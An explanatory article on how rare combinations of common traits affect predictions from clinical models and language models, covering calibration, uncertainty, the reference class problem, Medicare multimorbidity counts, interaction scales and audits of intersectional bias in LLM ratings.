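# Recognizing when a person's combination of traits is rare in a model's training data

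## What a prediction about one person rests on

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient will need a hospital bed within a year, given their age and diagnoses. Medical researchers publish thousands of such models every year, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025). People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same sort of question in ordinary words. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults in which 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose and 25% used them to work out what was causing their symptoms. Some American school districts also use AI to draft individualized education programs, the plans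 that set goals and support for a student with a disability, according to *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026).

All of these models learn from past cases. Each of a person's traits can be common even when very few people have all of them. There may then be only a handful of past cases that closely match that person, or none, so the prediction has to rely on cases that match only in part.

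### Learning from a table of records

A medical model is usually trained on a table with one row per patient. Most columns hold traits, which can be any recorded facts about a person, such as a diagnosis, an age band or a first language. One column holds the outcome.

In an invented table of 10,000 patients, conditions A and B each affect 2%. The conditions are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having the other, so the share with both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 4 patients. The outcome to predict is a hospital stay within a year.

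| Conditions | Patients | Had a hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9,604 | 960 (10%) |
| A only | 196 | 39 (20%) |
| B only | 196 | 39 (20%) |
| Both | 4 | 2 (50%) |

A new patient, who is not in the table, has both conditions.

Each row above is a cell, which consists of all the people who share one particular combination of traits. A subgroup is any set of people picked out by one or more traits, so it can include more than one cell. The subgroup with condition A has 200 members and spans two cells. The marginal frequency of a trait is how often it occurs regardless of a person's other traits, which is 2% for A. The joint frequency is how often traits occur together, which is 0.04% for A and B. The training distribution is the mix of cases a model learned from, with the frequency of each kind. Here it is 96.04% with neither condition, 1.96% with A only, 1.96% with B only and 0.04%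 with both.

Real traits are seldom independent. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* (Shayakhmetova, Tasbolatuly and colleagues, 2026) used a US health survey of 8,285 people to predict who has antibodies to common allergens. Of these people, 2,767 had a low total level of the allergy antibody IgE, and 338 had a markedly high share of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. If the two traits were independent, about 113 people would have had both, but only 36 did.

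The simplest way to learn from such a table is to copy it, predicting the average outcome in each person's cell. The allergy model nearly does this when it uses only those two blood measures, with nine cells and nine possible answers. For the new patient with A and B, copying gives a prediction of 50%, based on four people.

Most models pool evidence across cells instead. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, uses a formula of this kind:

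log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the risk, each x is a trait (1 if the person has it, 0 if not, or a measurement such as age), and each b is a weight. Training picks the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. CRASH, a tool for patients with head injuries, works this way. Riley and colleagues show that, for a hypothetical 54-year-old, it predicts a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months.

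A simpler formula, which adds percentage points, suits the invented table. The base risk is 10%, and conditions A and B each add 10 points, so the new patient's predicted risk is 30%. Almost all the evidence for that figure comes from people who do not have both conditions. The formula gives a number for every combination of traits, including combinations that nobody in the table had, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether anyone in the table had that combination.

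*The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a paper from Massachusetts General Hospital, describes this as a bias against unusual patients. Training minimizes the average error over all rows, so common cases dominate, and the four patients with both conditions count for only 0.04% of that average's weight. This weighting alone does not necessarily harm them. If A and B each add ten points in everybody, the formula can learn both effects from the 392 patients with exactly one condition and add them together for patients with both.

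### Learning from text

To train a language model, software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first stage of training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model as an approximation to the distribution of the training text. A later stage shapes how the model answers questions.

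A language model has far too few parameters to store its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that each parameter can store about 3.6 bits. They also mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the same rate holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, but they retain most of the text only as general patterns. Matching an output to the training text takes a separate tool, such as *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025).

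A language model has no table of cases to count, so it cannot look up how many people with both A and B its training text described. A chatbot with web search may find a published figure, but that figure counts patients, not descriptions in the training text. The model was also shaped by how often people write about a combination. Doctors publish reports on striking cases rather than dull ones, so a combination can be rare in clinics but prominent in print, or the reverse.

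Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a particular person's birthday has nothing else to infer it from. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Medical risks are easier to infer, because text about trait A and text about trait B are both relevant to a patient who has both traits.

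### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. If the formula puts the new patient's risk of a hospital stay at 30%, its confidence in the answer "no hospital stay" is 70%. A language model's confidence is harder to define because it can be taken from the probabilities of the words, from a percentage included in its answer, or from how often its answers agree when the same question is asked repeatedly.

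A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The formula gives a 20% risk to the 392 patients with exactly one condition, and 78 of them had a hospital stay, so it is well calibrated for that group. Shayakhmetova and colleagues found similar calibration on real data. For people with low IgE, their model predicted a 12.9% to 21.1% probability of having the antibodies, and 13.8% of those people had them.

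Calibration is necessarily a property of groups. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same values on the chosen predictors. Choosing different predictors changes the group, and therefore the risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates it with a man named Sam, whose combination of characteristics is unique, so no table of deaths contains a group of people just like him. Adding traits makes the problem worse, since fourteen yes-or-no traits already produce 16,384 possible combinations, more than the number of patients in the invented table. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that data can still prove a model wrong about the average of a large group. Multicalibration,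 a stricter standard, requires approximate calibration within every one of many overlapping subgroups.

Abstention means withholding an answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is too low. With a cut-off of 75%, the formula would give a prediction for a patient with A only (80% confident of no hospital stay) and refer the patient with both conditions to a doctor. For language models, *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusal to provide an answer, while the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) also count replies that express high uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues explain that both kinds may be rare because most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score.

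The 75% rule is flawed because it ignores how rare the patient's combination of traits is. It sends the new patient to a doctor because a 30% risk is closer to 50% than a 20% risk is. A patient with a 30% risk from a cell of 3,000 people would also be sent to a doctor.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

A figure such as 30% involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the outcome itself. Even someone who knew that the risk with condition A was exactly 20% could not tell which patients would end up in hospital. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For patients with A only, 196 cases are enough to estimate the risk fairly well, and most of the remaining uncertainty is chance. For patients with both conditions, the risk itself is uncertain. Four patients are hardly enough to distinguish a true risk of 30% from one of 60%,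 because two hospital stays among four patients would occur 26% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second.

An interval around the estimate shows some of this. For the 54-year-old with a head injury, the CRASH tool gives a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Riley and colleagues contrast it with an interval from 8.1% to 89.1%, which would give a doctor little guidance. They warn that estimates are less certain for people with less common combinations of traits. Effective sample size expresses the same uncertainty as the number of identical cases whose average outcome would be as certain as the model's prediction, if the model is correct.

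Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. When only the random sample of training patients changed, the middle 95% of estimates for one patient spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000 (most of them synthetic copies of real data). When the method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital changed as well, the span was 46 points with 400 patients and still 39 with 10,000. Accuracy over the whole group hardly changed. An interval that reflects only sampling can therefore look reassuringly narrow even when other defensible models give the same patient different estimates.

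More data also has to come from the right people. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case in which every training example comes from one region, the question concerns another, and the first region holds no information about the second. No amount of data from the first region helps, but a single observation from the second can answer the question. If a small share of the data does come from the second region, the amount needed is inversely proportional to that share. In the invented table the share is 0.04%, so collecting 100 patients with both conditions takes 250,000 ordinary records, or 100 records of such patients from a clinic that treats them. Young's case is extreme, since patients who have only A do provide some information about patients who have both A and B. How much they provide depends on whether the two conditions act separately.

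*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty from both chance and ignorance, notes that recording an additional feature can reduce what had looked like chance. A kidney test might split the patients with both conditions into a safer and a riskier group, but the data include only four such patients, so each group would be even smaller.

### A student with three familiar traits

Schools meet the same problem with a student who is learning English, has a learning disability and is gifted in mathematics. Teachers know each trait well. About 15% of US public school students have a disability, according to a federal estimate in a position paper from the National Association for Gifted Children (NAGC), but far fewer have all three traits, and school records probably show fewer still. NAGC warns that a disability may hide a student's strengths. Tempo+'s *Identifying Gifted Multilingual Students*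 (2026) reports that gifted programs admit too few English learners, and *Twice Exceptional, Thrice Ignored?* (2026) describes difficulties in identifying gifted bilingual students with special needs. A student with all three traits may be recorded as having only two, and a model trained on those records would then count the student under the wrong combination of traits.

The omission can carry over into a plan. Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026) describes a special education teacher, Casey Celeste, who asks ChatGPT to draft goals from a student's reading level, recent test data and notes on interests and frustrations, leaving out the student's name. If nobody has noticed the mathematical gift, the notes won't mention it, and the goals probably won't either. If the notes do mention it, the draft may still treat reading support and advanced mathematics separately, when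 the student needs hard problems in simple English.

### Three separate questions

Whether a model handles such a person well comes down to three questions:

- Does the model detect that the combination is rare in its training data?
- Does the rarity make the answer worse?
- Does the reply give the person a warning they can use?

The estimate for the patient with conditions A and B can be sound even though few people in the training data have both. Suppose the true risk with both is 30%, which matches the formula's result. A program that counts matching rows will correctly flag the patient's combination as rare, but if it then abstains, the patient won't receive an accurate estimate.

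If the drugs for A and B interfere with each other and the true risk is 60%, the formula still returns 30%, with no sign that the estimate is wrong. Adding the row counter produces a flag but doesn't correct the estimate.

Detecting that a combination is rare does not guarantee a useful reply either. "Everyone is different, so please consult your doctor" applies equally to all 10,000 patients. A useful warning would mention that only four patients in the data had both conditions, that the 30% figure is based on the assumption that the two risks add up, and that a pharmacist could check whether the drugs interfere. A language model could give the advice about the drugs without any measure of rarity if its training text included a guideline on that pair.

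## Joint rarity, and which people count as similar

A combination of traits is jointly rare in a data set when fewer cases than a chosen minimum have all the traits, although each trait on its own reaches that minimum. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, suggest a minimum of about 30, and cite advice from survey research to find 20 to 50 people for each minor subgroup. In the invented table, conditions A and B have 200 patients each but only four patients have both, so the pair is jointly rare. In a table of a million patients with the same frequencies, 400 would have both conditions, so the pair would no longer be jointly rare, although the patients themselves would be no different.

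A single rare trait is easier to detect than a rare combination of common traits. If only three of the 10,000 patients have condition D, every combination that includes D is rare too, and checking the column for D is enough to find this out. Checking one column is also enough to spot a value outside the observed range, such as a new patient aged 104 when the oldest patient in the table is 95. With joint rarity, every column looks normal. Asudeh and colleagues give the example of teenagers with graduate degrees. A data set can contain plenty of teenagers and plenty of people with graduate degrees but almost nobody who is both a teenager and a degree holder.

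It is also easy to confuse joint rarity with a pair that occurs less often than independence predicts. Schiltz (2022), in *Prevalence of multimorbidity combinations and their association with medical costs*, measures the latter with a ratio called lift, which is the observed frequency of a combination divided by the frequency expected if its traits were independent. A lift below 1 means that the traits tend to avoid each other. The two ideas come apart in both directions:

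| Pair | Expected | Observed | Lift | Jointly rare (minimum 30)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in the invented table | 4 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Two invented conditions with 50 patients each | 0.25 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| Low IgE and high eosinophils in the allergy survey | 113 | 36 | 0.32 | No |

The conditions in the middle row occur together much more often than chance would predict, but a model still has only five patients to learn from. Lift is useful for finding diseases with a shared cause, but the plain count matters more for judging how much evidence a model had.

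### How the count falls as traits are added

If each of k independent traits affects a share p of n people, the expected number with all k traits is n × pᵏ. For 10,000 people:

| Share with each trait | One trait | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 0.08 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 80 | 16 | 3 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 625 | 313 |

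If each trait affects a fifth of people, the number of patients who share all of the traits falls below 30 at the fourth trait. If each affects half of people, it falls below 30 at the ninth. A bigger table helps less than one might expect, because having ten times as many patients multiplies the count for every combination by ten, while adding two more traits at 20% each divides it by 25.

Illnesses tend to occur together, so the number of people who share a combination falls more slowly as conditions are added than it would if the conditions were independent. Schiltz used a national household survey from 2016 to 2019 to look for common combinations of 20 chronic conditions among US adults. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, 223 each had a million or more adults under treatment, including 34 combinations of four conditions. All 223 had a lift above 1, meaning they occurred more often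 than independence predicts. High blood pressure, high blood fats, diabetes and cardiovascular disease occurred together 38.6 times as often as independence predicts.

A million people is about 0.4% of US adults, so a random sample of 10,000 adults would contain about 40 people with even the least common of these combinations. Having several illnesses therefore does not make a person jointly rare. But Schiltz counted everyone who had at least the named conditions, so a patient with high blood pressure, diabetes and arthritis counts towards all three possible pairs. Fewer people have only the conditions in a given combination, and this smaller count is the relevant one if a model predicts the average outcome for each exact combination.

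### Combinations among 32.9 million patients

MaCurdy and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Challenges in Controlling Medicare Spending*, counted exact combinations of illnesses in the 2009 records of 32.9 million people in traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. They took the 71 condition categories Medicare used to adjust payments and merged those that differed only in severity, which left 44 illnesses. They assigned an illness to a patient for a month if a qualifying diagnosis appeared on a claim in that month or in the two months on either side, and recorded each patient's set of illnesses for each month.

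| Illnesses in the month | Patient-months | Distinct combinations | Patient-months per combination | Average monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96,090,578 | 44 | 2,183,877 | $424 |
| 2 | 48,797,948 | 932 | 52,358 | $845 |
| 3 | 24,476,762 | 10,784 | 2,270 | $1,526 |
| 4 | 12,926,046 | 60,332 | 214 | $2,542 |
| 5 | 7,235,988 | 175,975 | 41 | $3,909 |
| 6 | 4,229,539 | 305,757 | 14 | $5,602 |
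| 8 | 1,527,395 | 354,040 | 4 | $9,853 |

In a year of records from nearly 33 million people, 932 of the 946 possible pairs of illnesses occurred, but about 96% of the 7,059,052 possible sets of six never did. The 8.7 million patients with diabetes had 1,088,021 distinct combinations of illnesses. With Medicare's own 71 categories, the same patients had 3.3 million combinations, and each combination of six illnesses appeared in an average of only four months of patient records.

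These are counts of patient-months rather than people. A diabetic who has a stroke in June has one combination in spring and another in summer, so one person can account for several combinations in a year. A patient who stays in the same state from January to May adds five patient-months to a single combination, so the table's 14 patient-months represent fewer than 14 people in many cases. In the study, 1,699,076 people spent at least one month with six illnesses, which puts the average number of different people per combination between 5.6 and 13.8. That is well below 30, even in one of the largest medical data sets in the world.

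Patients with many illnesses also account for a large share of payments: months with six or more illnesses made up 3% of all months but 31% of payments. Costs rose faster than the number of illnesses. A month with no listed illness cost $149 on average and a month with one cost $424, a difference of $275. If every illness added $275, a month with six would cost about $1,800, but the actual figure was $5,602. Beyond the third illness, each additional illness raised the average cost per illness by roughly $100 to $150.

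MaCurdy and Bhattacharya suggest several reasons. A drug that a patient takes for one condition may rule out the best drug for another. Doctors also have little evidence on unusual combinations and may resort to trial and error, in which case rarity itself would raise the cost of care. The study did not test these explanations, and its averages compare different people with different illnesses. A month with respiratory arrest cost $16,458 on average, while a month with diabetes cost $1,509. If patients with six illnesses have more of the expensive ones, cost per illness will rise even when no illness makes another more expensive to treat.

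A general rule that more illnesses cost disproportionately more would get some pairs wrong. *Multimorbidity healthcare expenditure in Belgium* found that several conditions in one person mostly cost no more than the same conditions in separate patients, and sometimes less. In German insurance claims, *Economic Burden and Cost Patterns of Cardio-Renal-Metabolic (CRM) Multimorbidity* found that heart and kidney disease together cost €1,725 a year more than the sum of their separate effects, while kidney and metabolic disease together cost €1,617 less.

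### The same patients, sorted more coarsely

Small studies run out of matching patients much sooner. Eckardt, Brettschneider and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Health Care Costs in Elderly Patients with Multiple Chronic Conditions*, studied 1,050 patients aged 65 to 85 from German general practices and included 1,047 disease combinations. The abstract gives little detail about these combinations, but Healthcare Economist, a blog that quotes from the full paper, describes them as unique. If so, at least 1,044 of the patients had a combination that nobody else in the study had.

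The study's design encouraged this. According to *Effects of multiple chronic conditions on health care costs* (König, Leicht and colleagues, 2013), which describes the same group, every patient had to have at least three conditions from a list of 29. The organizers left the most common conditions off that list to get a wider range of disease patterns. Family doctors then reported on 46 conditions. The average patient had seven, and there are more than 53 million possible combinations of seven conditions out of 46.

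König and colleagues nevertheless predicted these patients' costs from large groups. They used a decision tree, which repeatedly splits patients by the trait that best separates high costs from low ones and stops when no remaining trait makes a statistically significant difference. For total costs, the tree used only two conditions. The 24 patients with Parkinson's disease cost €11,042 on average over six months. Among the rest, the 129 with heart failure cost €6,081 and the 897 without it cost €3,127. Although nearly all of these patients had a unique combination of the 46 conditions, most had hundreds of counterparts when compared on only these two.

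Egan, Sutherland and colleagues (2019), in *A cluster-based approach for integrating clinical management of Medicare beneficiaries*, used a similar approach with 44,645 patients. They merged related diagnoses, so that lymphoma and metastatic cancer both became "cancer", and had software sort the patients into 13 groups with similar illnesses. The smallest group had 794 members. But each group mixes people whom a doctor would treat differently. In the group named for heart failure, 55% of patients had diabetes and 23% had cancer, and an average for the whole group doesn't distinguish these patients from the rest. The German groups have the same weakness. Among the 897 patients with neither Parkinson's disease nor heart failure, the standard deviation of costs was €5,535, larger than the average cost.

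### Listing the combinations that a data set lacks

Someone who maintains a data set may want a list of every combination of traits that has too few cases. The complete list would be too long to read, because every larger combination that contains a rare pair is at least as rare as the pair. Asudeh and colleagues shorten the list to what they call maximal uncovered patterns.

A pattern fixes the values of some traits and leaves the others open. With 1 for "has it", 0 for "does not have it" and X for "open", the pattern 11X matches everyone with traits A and B, whether or not they have C. A pattern is uncovered if fewer rows than the chosen minimum match it. An uncovered pattern is a maximal uncovered pattern if opening any one of its fixed traits gives a pattern that reaches the minimum.

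Suppose that 20% of the 10,000 invented patients also have a condition C, independently of A and B. Three yes-or-no traits give 27 patterns, since each trait can be 1, 0 or X. With a minimum of 30, these are the ones that matter:

| Pattern (A, B, C) | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1XX | 200 | Enough cases |
| X1X | 200 | Enough cases |
| 1X1 | 40 | Enough cases |
| X11 | 40 | Enough cases |
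| 11X | 4 | Maximal uncovered pattern |
| 110 | 3 | Uncovered, but 11X already implies it |
| 111 | 1 | Uncovered, but 11X already implies it |

The other 20 patterns all have enough cases, so 11X is the only entry on the list. If A, B and C each affected 10% of patients instead, each pair would occur together in 100 patients and all three in 10. The only entry would then be 111, and checking only pairs would miss it.

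Even this shortened list can be enormous. Asudeh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always produce it in polynomial time, meaning within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the data's size. In their proof, they use a table with n rows and n yes-or-no traits, where n is even, and set the minimum at n/2 + 1. The first row has a 1 only for the first trait, the second row only for the second trait, and so on.

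Take any pattern that fixes half of the traits at 0 and leaves the rest open. Each fixed trait excludes exactly one row, so n/2 rows match, one too few. Opening up any fixed trait readmits one row and reaches the minimum. Every way of choosing half of the traits therefore gives a maximal uncovered pattern. Another n patterns, each fixing a single trait at 1, also qualify because each matches only one row. With four traits the list has 10 entries, with 20 traits it has 184,776, and with 40 traits it has about 138 billion. (The paper states that the total exceeds 2ⁿ, which is too high, since 2⁴ is 16. The growth is still exponential, so the theorem stands.)

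The problem is hard because the list is long, but a model assessing one patient doesn't need the list. It can count the rows that match that patient in a single pass through the table. Finding which part of the patient's combination makes it rare takes more work, but someone with six illnesses has only 64 subsets to check.

The choice of columns is harder to automate. Asudeh and colleagues say that a human expert must pick the traits of interest, rule out combinations that could not realistically occur, and decide how fine the patterns should be. Their method takes these choices as given.

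### The reference class problem

The need for such a choice is the basis of the main objection to the whole idea of joint rarity. This is the reference class problem again: a person's estimated risk depends on the group, or reference class, behind the estimate. John Venn discussed it in 1866. Applied to sparse data, the argument runs as follows:

1. Counting the cases similar to a person requires a list of traits that define "similar".
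2. With a long enough list, nobody else matches, so everyone is unique.
3. Different lists give different counts, and often different risks.
4. The data do not single out one list as the right one.
5. So "this person's combination is sparse in the data" has no definite meaning until someone says which traits matter.

The German patient data come close to demonstrating step 2 with 46 medical conditions alone. The invented table illustrates step 3, since the new patient with A and B belongs to several classes in it. The rate of hospital stays is 10.4% among all 10,000 patients, 20.5% among the 200 with A, 20.5% among the 200 with B, and 50% among the four with both.

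Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a starker case from the philosophical literature. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only 10 pay. Ten of those attending are Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% going by the whole crowd, 10% going by the Scouts and 33% going by the Canadians. (Read strictly, the figures give Alfred away. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians can fit among ten payers only if one person is both, so Alfred paid. Had eleven people paid, the puzzle would stand.)

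Most replies dispute step 4. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well when the classes are nested. For the patient with A and B, the narrowest class has only four members, too few for reliable statistics, so the rule falls back on the people with A or the people with B. Both classes give 20.5%, but their agreement is misleading because each condition appears to double the risk, and an estimate from either class leaves out the effect of the other condition. The rule gives no answer for Alfred, because neither the class of Scouts nor the class of Canadians contains the other.

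Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, wanted the class to be homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the rate. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody can verify this with limited data, because it requires checking every possible division. The decision tree in the German study is a practical approximation, since it stops dividing when the data show no significant difference. But such a tree will seldom separate out a jointly rare combination. If the true risk for patients with both conditions were 20%, two or more hospital stays among four patients would still happen 18% of the time. A tree with the usual 5% cut-off would therefore keep those four patients grouped with everyone else who has A, even if their true risk were 60%.

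Another reply is to treat a probability as a degree of belief about one person, with no class involved. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that the problem remains, because this leaves open which facts about the world should constrain the belief. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that every theory of probability informative enough to guide action faces some version of the problem. His partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The risk given A and the risk given both A and B are then correct answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but a doctor still has to decide which one to act on.

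Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem has no statistical solution for a single person, but argue that it shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. If two models fit the data equally well but often disagree, researchers can group all the people for whom the first model predicts a clearly higher risk than the second, and check the group's average outcome. That average cannot match both models' predictions, so at least one model is wrong about the group and can be corrected. Repeating this makes the models more accurate and brings their predictions closer together. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases are enough to make two reasonably good models agree to within 5 percentage points for 95% of people.

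That guarantee does little for someone with a jointly rare combination, who can easily be in the other 5%. In the invented table, copying each cell's average gives the patient with A and B a 50% risk, while adding the separate effects gives 30%. The two methods give almost the same risk for everyone else. Because they differ for only 0.04% of patients, they already meet Roth and Tolbert's standard, so the procedure would not resolve the disagreement. By the same formula, lowering the tolerance to 0.04% would raise the number of cases required from 34,000 to about 740 billion.

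So the objection holds against any all-purpose score for how unusual a person is, but it is weaker against a count that comes with a list of traits and a reason for choosing them. No patient in the table may share the new patient's two conditions and exact date of birth, but nobody expects the exact date to change a drug's effect. The count of four patients with both A and B is useful if the treatments might interfere with each other. But the rarer a combination is, the less evidence the table provides about whether it matters, so the reason for grouping rare traits together has to come from elsewhere, such as pharmacology or a doctor's experience.

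### One patient, many defensible models

Agreeing on the traits would still not determine the estimate. In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, every model could use the same six predictors: the patient's age, the level of a blood marker, and four ultrasound features of the tumour. The researchers varied other choices on which competent teams might differ. They tried 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining measurements or filling in missing ones, and training data from 3 hospitals, for a total of 594 versions. They trained each version on 100 random samples.

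With 10,000 training cases, the middle 95% of estimates spanned about 5 percentage points for some patients and 99 percentage points for one patient.

Such differences can change treatment. A common rule in this field is to recommend specialist surgery when the risk of cancer is 10% or more. When the models were trained on 10,000 cases, an average of 11% of them disagreed with the majority about whether a given patient had reached that threshold. When only the random sample varied, the figure was 1%. Accuracy over the whole group hardly changed, so it gave little reason to prefer one model to another.

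Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can still be worth using if it improves decisions on average and doctors discuss the uncertainty with their patients. Roth and Tolbert's procedure could reduce some of the disagreement, but it needs outcomes from the population where the model will be used. The Belgian hospital that supplied the test patients had records of only 1,122 operations over 17 years, about a thirtieth of the 34,000 cases in Roth and Tolbert's example.

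These averages cover all 100 test patients, so they do not show whether the models disagreed most about people with unusual combinations of traits. They probably understate the problem in one respect, because the researchers never added a seventh predictor or replaced one of the six. Either change would have altered who counted as similar to each patient.

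## When a rare combination makes the prediction wrong

Whether a rare combination makes a prediction worse depends on how its traits act together. The true risk for a patient with conditions A and B has four parts:

risk with both = base risk + effect of A + effect of B + interaction

The effect of A is what A adds to the risk of someone without B, and the effect of B is what B adds to the risk of someone without A. The first three parts sum to the additive prediction. The interaction is the true risk minus that prediction, and it can be positive, negative or zero.

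A model can be wrong about any of the four parts, but joint rarity matters only for the interaction. The invented table has plenty of evidence about the base risk and the separate effects, but only the four patients with both conditions provide evidence about the interaction. If a model gets the other three parts right and assumes no interaction, its error equals the true interaction.

A model can also learn an interaction that doesn't exist. If the true risk of a hospital stay with both conditions is 30%, the 50% prediction copied from the four patients' average is 20 points too high because of noise. So joint rarity does harm when the model misses a real interaction or learns a false one.

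### "No interaction" depends on the scale

Take a second outcome for the same patients, a serious fall within a year. The risk is 5% with neither condition and 10% with A alone or B alone. There are at least three reasonable answers to what the risk should be with both if the conditions do not interact:

| Rule | Calculation | Risk with both |
|---|---|---|
| Add percentage points | 5 + 5 + 5 | 15% |
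| Add log-odds | odds of 0.053 × 2.11 × 2.11 = 0.235 | 19% |
| Multiply relative risks | 5 × 2 × 2 | 20% |

The odds of a fall are the chance of a fall divided by the chance of no fall. They are 5/95 (0.053) with neither condition and 10/90 (0.111) with one, an increase by a factor of 2.11. Adding log-odds means multiplying the odds by 2.11 once for each condition.

If the true risk with both is 19%, the conditions interact positively in percentage points, not at all in log-odds, and slightly negatively in relative risks. All three descriptions are correct. Percentage points are the natural scale for someone who wants to know how many extra falls to expect, but logistic regression adds log-odds, so it would predict 19% even if the pair were absent from its training data. The person using the software may never have thought about which scale to use.

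The three rules nearly agree here because the risks are low. But with a base risk of 10% and a risk of 40% for each condition alone, adding percentage points gives 70%, adding log-odds gives 80%, and multiplying relative risks gives an impossible 160%.

The same problem comes up in real patient records. *Association between cardiometabolic disease multimorbidity and all-cause mortality*, a study of 2 million patients in UK general practices, found 348 excess deaths per 10,000 people a year among those with both diabetes and stroke, fewer than the 393 predicted from the separate risks. Yet a supplementary analysis on the additive scale found some evidence of an interaction between the two diseases, which shrank but did not disappear after the researchers allowed for patients' other illnesses.

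### What four patients can reveal

Suppose the medicines for A and B both lower blood pressure, and taking them together raises the true risk of a fall to 40%. All three rules then predict a risk that is at least 20 percentage points too low.

The four patients with both conditions are probably too few to reveal the error. The chance that none of them falls is 0.6⁴, or 13%, if the true risk is 40%, and 0.81⁴, or 43%, if it is 19%. If none of them falls, the data therefore favour 19% over 40% by only about three to one, and are still compatible at the usual 95% level with any risk up to 53%.

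A formal test does little better. To reject a risk of 19% at the usual 5% level, at least three of the four patients would have to fall, which happens only 18% of the time when the true risk is 40%. With 30 such patients, the test would detect the higher risk 82% of the time, but finding 30 requires a table of 75,000 people. To learn which scale is right, the test would have to distinguish a risk of 15% from one of 20%, which would need about 340 patients with both conditions and a table of roughly 850,000 people.

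### Testing language models against an additive baseline

Testing hundreds of pairs of traits for interactions creates the opposite problem, false alarms. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in audits of how language models treat people with several identities. They wrote 10,000 descriptions of invented Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. They assigned these traits independently, except that religion had to fit caste. Fourteen models rated every person on 82 questionnaire items covering personality, anxiety and depression. The researchers then tested for interactions in the 738 pairs of traits that at least 50 people shared.

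Audits like this usually flag a pair when the ratings for people with both traits lie farther from a reference point than the ratings for people with either trait. This can happen even when the traits' effects simply add. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If these effects add, Muslim women lie √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, farther than either group. Rahul and colleagues prove that when two traits shift the ratings by equal distances and their effects simply add, the usual criterion is still met whenever the angle between the shifts is less than 120 degrees. When the shifts point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel, and a real interaction can go undetected.

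Their alternative starts with a regression that gives every trait value its own effect and has no interaction terms. For each pair of trait values, it averages the differences between the actual ratings and the regression's predictions. The size of that average, adjusted for group size, is the pair's score. To find out how large scores could be by chance, the method keeps the predictions, randomly flips the signs of the differences and repeats the analysis 2,000 times. The flips cancel out any interaction but leave the separate effects intact. A pair counts as an interaction only if its score exceeds the highest score of any pair in 95% of those runs.

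To compare the two approaches, the researchers built data sets from real model answers, keeping the separate effects but removing all interactions. They also added interactions of known size to some of the data sets.

| | Usual criterion | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| False flags per data set with no interactions | 66.1 | 0.09 |
| Planted interactions found | 32% | 84% |
| Pairs flagged in 13 open models | 7.1% | 3.0% |

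The usual criterion raises so many false flags because its baseline is data in which auditors have shuffled the identity labels. Shuffling removes the separate effects as well as the interactions, so almost any pair looks unusual by comparison. With the sign-flipping baseline, the criterion raised almost no false flags but found only the 32% of planted interactions reported in the table.

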